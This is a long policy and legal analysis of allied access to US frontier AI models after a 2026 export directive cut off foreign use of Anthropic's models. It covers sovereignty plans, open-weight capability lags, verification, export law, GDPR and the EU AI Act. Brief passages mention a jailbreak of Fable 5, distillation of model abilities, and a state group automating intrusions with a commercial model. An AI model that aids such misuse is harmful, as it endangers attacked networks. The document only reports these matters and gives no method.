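Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew a different lesson from the cutoff. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes him two days after it: "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation." The fault would lie with countries that accepted it and did not "build out and diversify". This argument is stronger than a complaint about Trump because it holds even if Washington behaves well. A country that depends on one supplier is exposed to that supplier's mistakes, bankruptcies and elections as well as its hostility.

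Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. But she also said the episode showed that Europe needs technological sovereignty and urged quick action to reduce dependence on foreign technology, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, as saying more bluntly that the restrictions were "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

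Several governments already had plans before the cutoff. In Canada, Carney launched a $2.3 billion national strategy on 4 June that includes a national supercomputer and sovereign computing infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The European Commission had proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries, along with large computing centres that it calls gigafactories. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The cutoff strengthened the case for all of these plans.

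The emerging policy stops short of cutting ties. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere described it to Axios as working with American companies where possible and building around them where it isn't. Cohere has an interest in this policy because it sells what such governments would buy, but the description fits what Canada and the EU have done.

#### The price in months

Self-reliance costs money and leaves a country with less capable models. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of that lost capability, because open-weight models are the best a country can have today without anyone's continuing permission. A government that has downloaded the weights can keep them regardless of any later export order.

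In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate how far open-weight models trail the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which set off the disputes of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at six to seven months on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had similar cyber ability to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

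These estimates use different tests and different models, so their differences don't show a trend. All of them put the lag at months. In June, Hurel described the claimed lag as widely cited but poorly proven, and the later measurements provide stronger evidence for it.

With a lag of six or seven months, a country that relied on open weights for cyber work on 16 October had something like the closed models of mid-March to mid-April. During that period, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release. That is a great deal of capability for a country to own outright, but it is also available to every attacker with enough computing power, and some attackers will have the newer closed models as well.

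ENISA waited longer than any other body discussed here, and the Mythos 5 it was testing on 10 September 2026 was three months old. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an open-weight model would have left ENISA four to seven months behind in cyber work, so waiting, though slow and humiliating, still gave it the better tool. AISI's own 17-day interruption set it back far less. For general work, Raschka puts the open-weight gap at three months, so ENISA would have been about as far behind with an open-weight model as it was after waiting.

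This counts in favour of sharing, but only if sharing resumes. A government choosing between the two has to weigh a guaranteed lag of a few months against a small chance of losing access permanently, perhaps during a crisis. Reasonable people will estimate that chance differently, but after the events of June 2026 they have reason to raise their estimates.

In some ways, the figures also make self-reliance look better than it is. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that downloads one replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one. Nobody can withdraw its copy, but the model may contain weaknesses that its makers or others planted, and the next version may not be open. An ally that refuses Chinese models is left with Ergo and a six-month lag, and still depends on an American company for Ergo's successor. Nobody has a comparable figure for a frontier model that Europe or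 Canada would build alone, but critics quoted by Stargardter say that Europe is years behind its American rivals.

A lag measured when an open model is released grows until the next one comes out. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that developers don't release publicly. An ally may be more than three months behind American agencies, which can use restricted models such as Mythos 5.1.

To run a large model, a country needs chips and data centres as well as weights, and American companies dominate chip design and cloud computing. A report that Brookings cites traced such dependencies through every layer of AI and concluded that no country, including the United States and China, can be entirely self-sufficient. It recommends what it calls managed interdependence, in which countries build their own capacity where it is feasible and worth the money, and cooperate on the rest.

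Supporters of self-reliance can accept most of this, because few of them need the best model in the world. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the leaders at Evian that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, according to SecurityWeek. A tax office or a hospital that loses its American supplier can carry on with a model from last spring. Skill and tools also make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings, and defenders can build the same kind of tools as attackers. Hurel points to a Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, built its own software around a commercially available model and used it to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

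A national model is almost useless for testing foreign ones, though. AISI cannot learn what GPT-6 Astra can do by examining a British model, however good. A government that wants to know about American systems before their launch still has to ask for access, and it may gain more from having good testers than from having a good model, as Britain's early access to Mythos suggests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a cheaper form of sovereignty, in which Britain would have its own firms, certified by the national accreditation body, that can evaluate the models used in critical infrastructure to a high standard.

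### Technical guarantees

The other three positions assume that a partner either has access or doesn't. Researchers in private computation and verification question that assumption. If a British institute could test an American model without being able to copy it, and the developer could not read the tests, both sides would have less reason to refuse because they would be risking less.

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues gave the idea its general form in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They argue that much of the reluctance to share comes from what they call the copy problem, which is that once someone has shared information, they can no longer control how the recipient uses it. This is made worse because people often cannot share the one fact that matters without revealing others bundled with it, and because any overseer they appoint to prevent misuse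 also needs oversight.

Their answer is to share the result of a computation instead of the material that went into it. This requires five things. The parties must be able to compute on data they cannot see, limit how much the result reveals about that data, check that the inputs are genuine, and check that the computation ran as agreed. They also need rules on who can change the arrangement, which is a political matter that hardware cannot settle.

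Related work on verification deals with countries that trust each other much less than allies do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for countries to check each other's compliance with rules on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would later prove to an inspector how the training run had produced it, without handing over the model or the data. The proposal covers compliance with an agreement, not access to a finished model. But if such methods can satisfy governments that expect each other to cheat, less demanding versions should be enough for allies.

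Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that people in the industry have urged Britain to invest boldly in verification, and they suggest that AISI develop a research programme with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. They think Britain is well suited to be an honest broker because AISI belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. It is doubtful that Washington would see AISI as neutral after September, when the US put British testers behind its own in the queue.

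The best objection is that most of the disputes of 2026 were over officials' wish to go first and to have the power to say no, rather than over secrets leaking from a test. Even a perfectly private testing system would have stopped working on 12 June, along with everything else that ran on Fable 5, because the order covered access by foreigners and made no exception for well-protected access. A technical guarantee can show that a partner kept to agreed terms, but it can't oblige the other side to offer terms.

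That objection holds for the September request but only partly for June. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that a model would pass into the wrong hands, which technology can reduce. A reliable way to verify users and their employers would also have let Americans keep their access and allowed Commerce to exempt a short list of allied institutions on the first day. Officials might still have refused to exempt anyone, since DW reports that they turned down Britain's request for an exemption, but they would have needed a reason other than practicality.

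Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can solve the copy problem itself. A tester who learns that a model can break into a certain kind of network knows it for good and can tell others. Careful design can limit what the tester learns, but protecting the rest still depends on vetting, contracts and trust.

### The countries outside the circle

People who debate allied access assume that allies are the right group to share with. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, attended the Evian summit as a guest and called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, DW reports. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, so that everyone applies similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

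Chatham House argues more generally that risks to global health, nuclear security and the financial system cross borders, so managing them takes at least some arrangements that include everyone, such as shared monitoring and emergency channels between governments. It says a "trusted partners" scheme for a few countries would increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without. These fears are reasonable, because attackers who cannot get into a bank in Frankfurt may try its branch or software supplier in a country without access to the model.

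Countries that allies exclude can also turn to Chinese models. Hurel notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from China's Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia give governments another alternative to American companies. These projects also bring expertise in local languages and conditions that a club of rich democracies mostly lacks. Singapore and Kenya, which belong to neither the G7 nor the Five Eyes, already contribute to the Network.

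Whether a country is a democracy also doesn't predict very well who will keep a model safe or whom the American government will favour. The partner that reportedly worried American officials over Mythos was in democratic South Korea. Chatham House observes that the American government has backed data centres on "democratic AI rails" in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy.

Macron would reply that some limit on who gets access is necessary, because if everyone can use a model early, hostile governments can too. That argument is hard to dispute for unreleased models, but it is much weaker for test methods, incident warnings and vulnerability fixes, which do little harm in most hands and lose much of their value if only allies receive them. Testing open-weight models requires no such limit. AISI could evaluate GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking anyone in Beijing, and an institute in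 Nairobi or Delhi could do the same.

### The questions behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much an American official should care about a hospital in Manchester. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact and law that have been answered or could be.

1. Does a person abroad who uses a model over a network receive an export under American law? If so, Commerce can enforce national review by letter. If not, Washington has to rely on requests, and a company could refuse them.

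2. What do privacy law and the EU AI Act allow allies to exchange, and what can they compel? The AI Office's powers could give Europe a route to American models that depends on neither friendship nor a European rival to them.

3. How safe is the encrypted link between allies, including against an eavesdropper who records the traffic now and hopes to decode it years later? Every form of sharing across a border needs a good answer.

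4. Can someone with shared access steal a model, or copy its abilities from its replies? National review is much easier to defend if an ally's login can become a rival's model, and much harder if thieves would go straight to the developer.

5. Can a tester examine a model without either side revealing its secrets, on models of the size that now matter and at a bearable cost? The case for technical guarantees depends on this.

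6. What have joint and cross-border tests found that one government working alone would have missed? Chatham House's argument for an allied circle needs examples.

7. Can military and intelligence channels carry AI models and results, given that allies built them for documents? If they can, some allies already have a trusted circle with rules and penalties. If they can't, even the closest partners will need something new.

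## Whether using a model from abroad counts as an export

When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, it treated using a US-hosted model from abroad as an export. Export law mostly deals with things that leave the country, such as machine tools, chips or a disk of software. When someone in London sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, only text crosses the Atlantic, and the model stays in Virginia. Several lawyers have since questioned whether the department had the power to treat this as an export, and nobody has reported a court ruling on the point.

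### How dual-use export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations.

An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A chip is a commodity, while the recipe for etching it is technology.

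BIS's control list gives each sensitive kind of item a code. An exporter checks the code, the destination and the customer to find out whether a shipment needs a licence. Items not on the list can usually go to most countries without a licence. The same system covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of hands within a foreign country.

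Technology can also count as exported without crossing a border. If a company in Texas shows a controlled recipe to a visiting French engineer, the law treats the company as having exported the recipe to France. This is called a deemed export, and it occurs only when there is a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

BIS can also act outside the list by sending a company a confidential "is-informed" letter that requires it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. BIS has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They often come before a public rule. Just Security calls the breadth of the letter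 to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered everyone in the world without an American passport or green card.

### Sending the weights and answering a prompt

Model weights fit export law fairly well, because a developer that sends them to London has sent a working copy of the model abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for that law. A foreign employee who handles the weights in California probably receives a deemed export, even if nothing is shipped abroad. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could therefore shut out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix a dangerous model.

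Someone who only sends prompts to a model never receives its weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays in the developer's possession. Similarly, a customer who sends a metal part to an American factory for cutting gets back the part but not the machine tool, and cannot build the tool by looking at the part.

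BIS itself long took this view of hosted software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary user of Fable 5 clearly meets most of these conditions, but the one about controlled technology is less certain because a model's reply might contain some.

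### The two grounds of the 12 June letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could examine Commerce's reasoning directly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds.

The first is a section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't limited to particular users in hostile countries, so it might support a worldwide requirement. But the same section requires an interagency process and public notice, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo asks in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce completed both before it identified the two models as emerging technology. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's position is that is-informed letters need no interagency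 review. That may be right about letters in general, but it doesn't show that Commerce had properly identified the technology first.

The second ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But Commerce's letter required a licence for every foreign person, even those with no link to a listed country. The term covers companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

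Commerce can justify going beyond the listed countries, because diversion usually passes through a party that looks harmless, such as a front company in a third country, and a control that covered only China and Russia would miss much of it. It is harder to see how "specific exports" can mean all exports to everyone, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

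Commerce drew finer distinctions two weeks later. Its letter of 26 June said it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", and it then cleared a list of American organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. A defender of Commerce could say that the finer distinctions became possible only after these promises. The promises also suggest that the power to require a licence was useful for bargaining, whether or not a court would uphold it.

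Neither the statute nor the regulation quite supports the letter on its own. The statute could apply worldwide, but it requires a process that Commerce may not have followed. The regulation does not require that process, but it covers only a short list of countries. Both also require that there be an item and that it be exported.

### Whether a user receives anything that the law controls

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. If a model is "technology", it should be information needed to develop, produce or use some other controlled item, but the letter did not name one. The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996 and was not written for AI.

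The argument against treating remote use as an export rests mainly on BIS's past statements. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Advisory opinions are weaker than regulations, and an agency can change its position. But it normally has to explain why, and a confidential letter to one company is a poor place to do that.

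A 2016 BIS rule also helps Anthropic's customers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the bureau said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A Fable user sees even less, since the weights, architecture and source code stay hidden.

The regulations treat ordinary software similarly. They distinguish source code, which programmers write and can read, from object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the exclusion covers a French engineer in Texas but not a customer using a model from Paris, who has to rely on the simpler argument that no part of the model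 left the United States.

#### The government's best reply

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to rely on the risk of distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its replies, then access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models this way. But distillation takes a great many replies, so it is a good reason to control bulk use by a suspected copier and a weak reason to require a licence for one question from an ordinary user in Canada. The treatment of object code also weakens the argument, because the law already tolerates the possibility that someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

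Rozenshtein raises a theory that seems stronger, which is that the controlled technology could be some of the model's replies rather than the model itself. Suppose that Fable 5 writes instructions for using a controlled hacking tool and sends them to a user in another country. The user has plainly received that information, so Commerce would not need to prove that using a model releases the model. This theory would also be consistent with BIS's old position on hosted software, which never exempted the release of controlled technology.

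The theory supports a much narrower order than the one Commerce sent. Most requests to a model have nothing to do with controlled items, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no category of reply. To justify a complete ban on the ground that some replies are dangerous, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic considered it minor.

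Even if both sides agreed on the facts, they could disagree about which facts matter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability at all. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks agencies will drift towards the second because it is easier to apply, since they would only need to test the model in question and not keep track of every other model. The second test would also allow agencies to control nearly every frontier model by letter.

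Anthropic has another possible defence. The regulations exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, and according to Harvard Law Review, this exemption could plausibly cover Fable 5. But relying on it could weaken Anthropic's main defence, because a company that says it has disseminated its model to the public comes close to conceding that using the model means receiving it.

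The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law has two weaknesses as an alternative to export controls. It bars the regulation of "informational materials", which may include a model's replies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The sources support a narrow power over particular dangerous replies better than they support the power that Commerce claimed.

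### The weights rule that nobody enforced

Commerce once had a published control designed for AI models, but it covered only their weights. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created a new control list code, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models.

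The control covered closed models whose training used at least 10^26 computational operations in total. According to King & Spalding, it left out smaller models and all open-weight ones. It could also apply to weights produced abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology, so a European company could have needed American permission to export its own model. But the rule also contained licence exceptions meant to ease exports to countries that BIS considered low-risk, and an ally could find out from the rule how it would be treated.

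Companies would have had to comply with much of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). American companies had protested, and so had partner governments that disliked its system of tiers.

Commerce did not complete the legal steps for another 18 months. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the code for weights was still formally in the regulations, but the department had publicly disowned it. The code would have been of limited use anyway, because a control on weights does not cover people who only send prompts. BIS removed the code on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

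The control list no longer has a specific entry for frontier model weights, the part of a model that most clearly counts as an exportable item. A developer could probably send them to an ally without a licence, unless another entry applied or BIS sent a letter requiring one. Oddly, for 18 days in June the same department required a licence for a foreigner to ask Fable 5 a question.

### Congress, the court and the November rule

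The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, reexports and transfers, with licences and penalties of its own (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The government would first have to determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

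Supporters wrote the bill mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud, and it may not cover a chatbot. The House version concerns remote access to "items", so a court would have to decide whether a hosted model is one. The Senate version concerns cloud infrastructure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington policy institute, calls that version's definition too narrow. A service that rents out computing power fits the idea of infrastructure better than a chatbot does. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, and on 30 July Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress.

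Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence against Commerce, because legislators would be unlikely to grant a power the department already had. The bill's Senate sponsors also said that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The argument is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and what the House believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

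Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the June letter. The startup makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 act and that the model and its replies are protected informational materials.

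A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which gives the government a good argument that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that Commerce could send another letter at any time, and Kessler's warning to companies that avoid voluntary review supports this. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the question will stay open until Commerce uses the power again, and the next shutdown may also end before a judge can rule.

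BIS published a rule on remote access in November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but it controls chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre when the exporter knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Singapore received no easier treatment for belonging to the Network, where it helps to develop AI tests.

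This rule attaches a condition to a physical chip that leaves the country or is transferred abroad, so BIS could write it without calling remote use an export. The same method cannot cover a foreign user of a model running in Virginia, because no chip has been exported. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without overturning it entirely.

Mayer Brown had suggested a more direct solution in June. BIS could define the abilities that worry it and publish a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. The November rule did not do this. According to S&P Global, Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

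### A Canadian engineer in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian engineer lives in Toronto and works for an American company on the list attached to the 26 June letter. On 27 June, the engineer asks Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in the company's software.

If remote use is an export, Anthropic exports something to Canada when the model replies, and would have needed a licence to do so between 12 and 26 June. The second letter removed that requirement, for both exports and deemed exports, for listed organisations and "their foreign national employees". The engineer can therefore use Mythos 5 from Toronto, but only because the employer is listed, and a neighbour who does the same job for a Canadian bank cannot use it.

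If remote use is not an export, neither the engineer nor the neighbour ever needed permission. The June letters changed what Anthropic was willing to offer, but not what the law required. This does not help the neighbour in practice, because a company that has received a letter from the Commerce Secretary is unlikely to risk its business on a legal argument.

Small changes to the case show where the two readings part. The table describes the position between 26 and 30 June.

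| Change to the case | If remote use is an export | If remote use is not an export |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer uses Fable 5 instead | Anthropic needs a licence, because the second letter covered only Mythos 5 | No licence |
| The employer is a separate Canadian subsidiary that is not on the list | Anthropic probably needs a licence | No licence |
| Anthropic runs the model on a server in Toronto | The weights and the replies are both exports | The weights are still an export |
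| The model gives instructions for using a controlled hacking tool | The reply is an export, and the second letter probably covers it | The reply may be an export of technology |
| A tester at AISI in London asks for Mythos 5 | Anthropic needs a licence, because the list is American | No licence, but Anthropic can decline |

Since 30 June, none of these people has needed a licence under that letter to use either model remotely. But if remote use is an export, Commerce can reimpose the requirement at short notice by sending another letter.

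### What a ruling or a statute would settle

A ruling against Commerce would make national review voluntary, at least for models that stay on American servers. Washington could still make requests, one of which was enough to interrupt AISI's access in September, and no court can order an unwilling developer to share a model. Supporters of national review would therefore lose less than the ruling might suggest, though the next company to receive a request would find it easier to refuse.

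Allies who want access on agreed terms might do better with a statute, even one that gave Commerce more power. If Congress clearly authorised BIS to control remote use, the bureau could publish thresholds and exempt named allies, much as the 2025 rule eased exports to low-risk countries. The Remote Access Security Act would permit this but not require it. Under a statute that let BIS keep acting by private letter, allies would be subject to the control without getting the exemption.

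Allies have reason to become self-reliant under either result, since Congress could reverse a ruling and a later administration could withdraw an exemption. A clear win for Commerce would make that reason considerably stronger. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning in the June letter could extend to any AI-driven cloud product, particularly in cybersecurity, so allies would have to consider their ordinary office software as well as frontier models.

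For people who favour technical guarantees, a court's reasons would matter more than which side won. If judges ruled that remote use is an export because replies can carry controlled information or help someone copy a model, a developer could try to avoid needing a licence by showing that its connection prevents both. If they ruled that any use by a foreigner releases the model, even a perfectly secure connection would need a licence.

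## What privacy law and the EU AI Act require of exchanges

American export law can stop a model from reaching an ally. European privacy law limits which personal data can leave Europe, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and model access from developers, including American ones.

### When an exchange contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if the information is already public. Britain kept a close copy of it after leaving the EU.

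Much of what allies exchange contains personal data. Training sets gathered from the web include names, photographs and posts. User logs hold whatever people typed, such as a patient's letter that a doctor asked a model to shorten. A report on a break-in may list the victims' account names and internet addresses. Test transcripts can also contain personal details, even though testers write most of their own prompts, because a model sometimes repeats such details from its training data.

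Model weights are a harder case. European data regulators concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract some of the data from it. A developer that sends weights abroad may therefore have to show that such extraction is very unlikely.

Anyone sharing personal data needs a legal ground for using it, such as consent or a public duty. If the recipient is outside the EU, the sender also needs a permitted route for the transfer. European regulators count it as a transfer when a separate organisation in Virginia reads data on a server in Frankfurt, even if it downloads nothing. Lawyers in Washington are still arguing over the similar question of whether remote use of a model is an export.

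Removing the personal data first is often easiest. A tester can report that a model revealed someone's home address without repeating the address. This works less well for incident reports, because the recipient may need the account names and internet addresses to find the same intruder.

### Sending the data abroad

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. Data can then go there without further safeguards.

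In December 2025 the Commission renewed Britain's EU adequacy decision, which covers both companies and public bodies, for six years. Japan's decision covers only businesses and Canada's only commercial organisations, so a government testing institute in Tokyo or Ottawa probably isn't covered.

The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026. CAISI cannot join because it is a government body. If the AI Office wanted to send AISI and CAISI an incident report with names in it, it could rely on the UK adequacy decision for AISI. For CAISI, it would need a separate agreement between public bodies or would have to remove the names.

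Companies outside the framework mostly use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved in advance and which bind the recipient to European rules. A European hospital could use them to send records to an American developer.

#### The framework in court

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance practices that failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

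Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, wants the Court of Justice to strike down the third EU-US data transfer agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. He argues that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance lacks independence, and that US intelligence agencies collect data in bulk with too few safeguards. The EU's lower court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

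The US Supreme Court created another difficulty on 29 June 2026 when it upheld, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and EU treaties require data protection oversight to be independent. The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the cases that ended the earlier arrangements, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb concludes that the framework's entire structure has collapsed.

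Officials disagree about the ruling's effect. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that it mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and leaves standard clauses unaffected. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was worried enough to ask the Commission for a review in July.

Klingvall's point about standard clauses is a fair answer to *Slaughter*, but it would be weaker if Latombe won. A company that uses the clauses must check whether the recipient's national law undermines them, and that check would be much harder to pass if the court found that American surveillance lacked safeguards.

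#### Police and security bodies

National police forces in the EU follow a separate directive, and Europol, the EU's police agency, has its own regulation. An adequacy decision for businesses therefore doesn't allow a police force to send case files to an American agency. Britain has one adequacy decision for businesses and another for police data. National security services are largely outside EU law.

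In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, ordered Europol to sort or delete large amounts of personal data. A few months later, lawmakers changed Europol's rules to let it keep processing data it already held, under certain conditions. The supervisor sued, and in November 2026 the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because the change did not directly affect the supervisor's legal position. Alexandersson (2026) objects in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the ruling ignores the supervisor's purpose. The court did not decide whether the change was lawful, so someone whose data Europol holds might still challenge it.

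### What Brussels can demand from a developer

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* summarises, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which include the frontier models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its hardware. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers in August 2026.

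Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but only if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model for this purpose and appoint outside experts.

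The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the access evaluators can have. Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, but it can extend to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. AISI can only get the same assurance if developers agree to it voluntarily.

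A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 11 September, "In extreme cases, we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

The Commission and its experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the experts must maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. These duties protect developers better than they protect an ally that helps the Commission. If AISI voluntarily supplied test results for proceedings against a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them without redactions, and under the regulation AISI would have agreed to this by supplying them. The regulation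 has exceptions for serious harm and for the confidential information of "other competent authorities", but it is unclear whether AISI counts as one, which it would want to know before sending any secret test questions.

### The 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

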